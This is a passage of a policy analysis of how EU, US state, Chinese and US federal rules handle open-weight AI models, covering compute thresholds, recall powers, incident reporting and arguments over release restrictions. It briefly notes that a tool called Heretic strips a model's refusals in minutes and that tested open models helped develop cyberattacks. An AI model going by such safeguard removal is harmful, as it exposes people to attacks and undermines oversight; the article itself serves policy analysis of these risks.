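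The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. Of the documents in the table, the code comes closest to covering harm that grows after release. Signatories must leave a safety margin for later improvements in capability, though they choose its size.

After release, signatories have to monitor the model and update their risk report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. For their most capable models, they generally also have to update the report at least every six months. But Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with a better model after about eight weeks. At that pace, a developer's open model would stop being its most capable long before the first six-month update was due, though the developer would still have to respond to any new evidence about the old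 model.

An open release can also weaken the protection of closed models. Under the code, a signatory doesn't have to apply the required security measures to a model that is less capable than one people can already download. This exemption makes some sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model, but it means one developer's release can permanently change which models others have to protect.

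The Commission's strongest power under the Act is to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (Article 93). It has had this power since 2 August 2026. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines "recall" for AI systems, the finished products, but not separately for models. Recalling a system means taking a measure aimed at returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Once other people have copies of an open model, its provider could only ask hosts and known users to cooperate.

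A recall request could still reduce use considerably. Large hosts would probably act on a formal finding from the Commission, and few established companies would want to keep a recalled model in their products.

The Act also does little to regulate people who make derivatives. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Heretic can remove a model's refusals in minutes, so someone who uses it would almost never reach that threshold. They therefore usually take on none of a provider's duties, even though they have made the model more dangerous. The original developer keeps its duties but can't control the derivative.

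### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it each year. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they deploy a new model. The law's definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so releasing open weights counts. The law does not require tests of modified versions.

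Developers have to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer of an open model may never discover an incident, in which case the deadline never starts.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from derivatives as well as from the original model. It would also have required them to be able to shut down every copy and derivative under their control. The shutdown requirement would not have applied to copies that other people had downloaded, so even this bill relied on precautions before release.

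New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so New York also relies mainly on disclosure.

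These laws may not apply to some of the most capable open models. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion weights for each token, and Z.ai reported training GLM-5 on 27 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, these figures imply about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations of initial training. If GLM-5.3's base model had similar training, Z.ai would have needed about 14 times as much computation in later training to reach the American threshold. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b, which correspond to at most about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the chips' rated speed for 16-bit calculations.

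Both estimates are also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although GLM-5.3's later training could have taken it past that level. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its capabilities. SB 53 has no comparable exception. A threshold based on computation is easy to apply, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to train dangerous abilities with less computation.

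### Chinese guidance and US federal policy

TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and state which uses they prohibit, according to Tse and colleagues. This guidance is not binding, and a prohibited-use clause is unlikely to stop someone who already intends to break the law. China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. They cover a chatbot that runs on GLM-5.3 more clearly than model weights hosted on a foreign website.

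In the United States, the Biden administration's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left the decision to release them with developers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

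The federal position may be changing. Axios reported in August 2026 that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they began to rival closed ones. The government had already shown in June, with its order on two Anthropic models, that it would restrict access to closed models it considered dangerous.

The government's main activity on open models has been testing them after release. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the US models it was compared with.

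Such findings help defenders decide what to prepare for, but they come too late to affect the release. They can also become outdated quickly. By the end of July, CAISI had found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits.

### The case for stricter conditions

Supporters of stricter rules argue that the time for correcting mistakes is getting shorter, and AISI's finding that the cybersecurity gap is narrowing supports their argument. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells competing closed models, but AISI has no such interest.

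An independent tampering evaluation before release is the easiest condition to justify, but the state laws don't require one. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to pay someone to fine-tune it for a few weeks. The results would also help other developers and defenders.

Restrictions on who can download a model are less reliable. If a developer gives the weights to 200 approved organisations, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. With 20 organisations, it is 18%. Meta's first Llama model leaked under a similar arrangement. Restricting downloads can therefore delay a leak, especially when the group is small, but developers still need to judge whether full publication would be acceptable.

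Keeping the weights on the developer's servers avoids this problem, and outside researchers can still study the model if the developer gives them deeper access than an ordinary API provides. Developers could also train a model so that its most dangerous abilities are in separate modules, then publish the rest. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. If it works on large models, it could preserve many benefits of open weights without relying on the model to refuse harmful requests.

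### The costs, and the risk of moving releases elsewhere

Opponents of restrictions say people would lose the benefits of open weights, which help hospitals, researchers and smaller firms and let communities adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk. Developers can also respond to regulation by leaving a market. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models.

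Strict rules in one country might also leave developers elsewhere to release the most capable open models. Axios described Chinese developers pressing ahead with releases while some American developers slowed theirs over security risks. If a Chinese developer would publish an equivalent model anyway, an American restriction would prevent little harm. It could increase harm if the replacement had weaker safeguards, although that difference matters less once people remove the safeguards.

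This argument partly weakens the one about lost benefits. If an equivalent foreign model is available, most hospitals and researchers can use it, so they lose little from the restriction. If no equivalent appears, they lose more, but the restriction also prevents more harm. Opponents therefore can't claim both that the benefits would be fully lost and that a replacement would cause all the same harm. The main exceptions are organisations that can't use Chinese models for legal or security reasons, and the domestic developer, which loses users and influence either way.

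Rules for hosts could reach foreign models more effectively than rules for domestic developers. Z.ai distributes GLM-5.3 through Hugging Face, which could require a published tampering evaluation before it accepts any highly capable model. People could still download models from ModelScope or by torrent, so the requirement would mostly affect casual users and businesses.

Regulators can limit the costs by applying strict conditions only to models with dangerous abilities, as Tse and colleagues recommend. But a focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks excludes the image generators that people use to make sexual pictures of women and children. Laws on the images themselves fill part of this gap. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. But victims have to find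 and report the images, often repeatedly, and the person who made them can keep using the same model.
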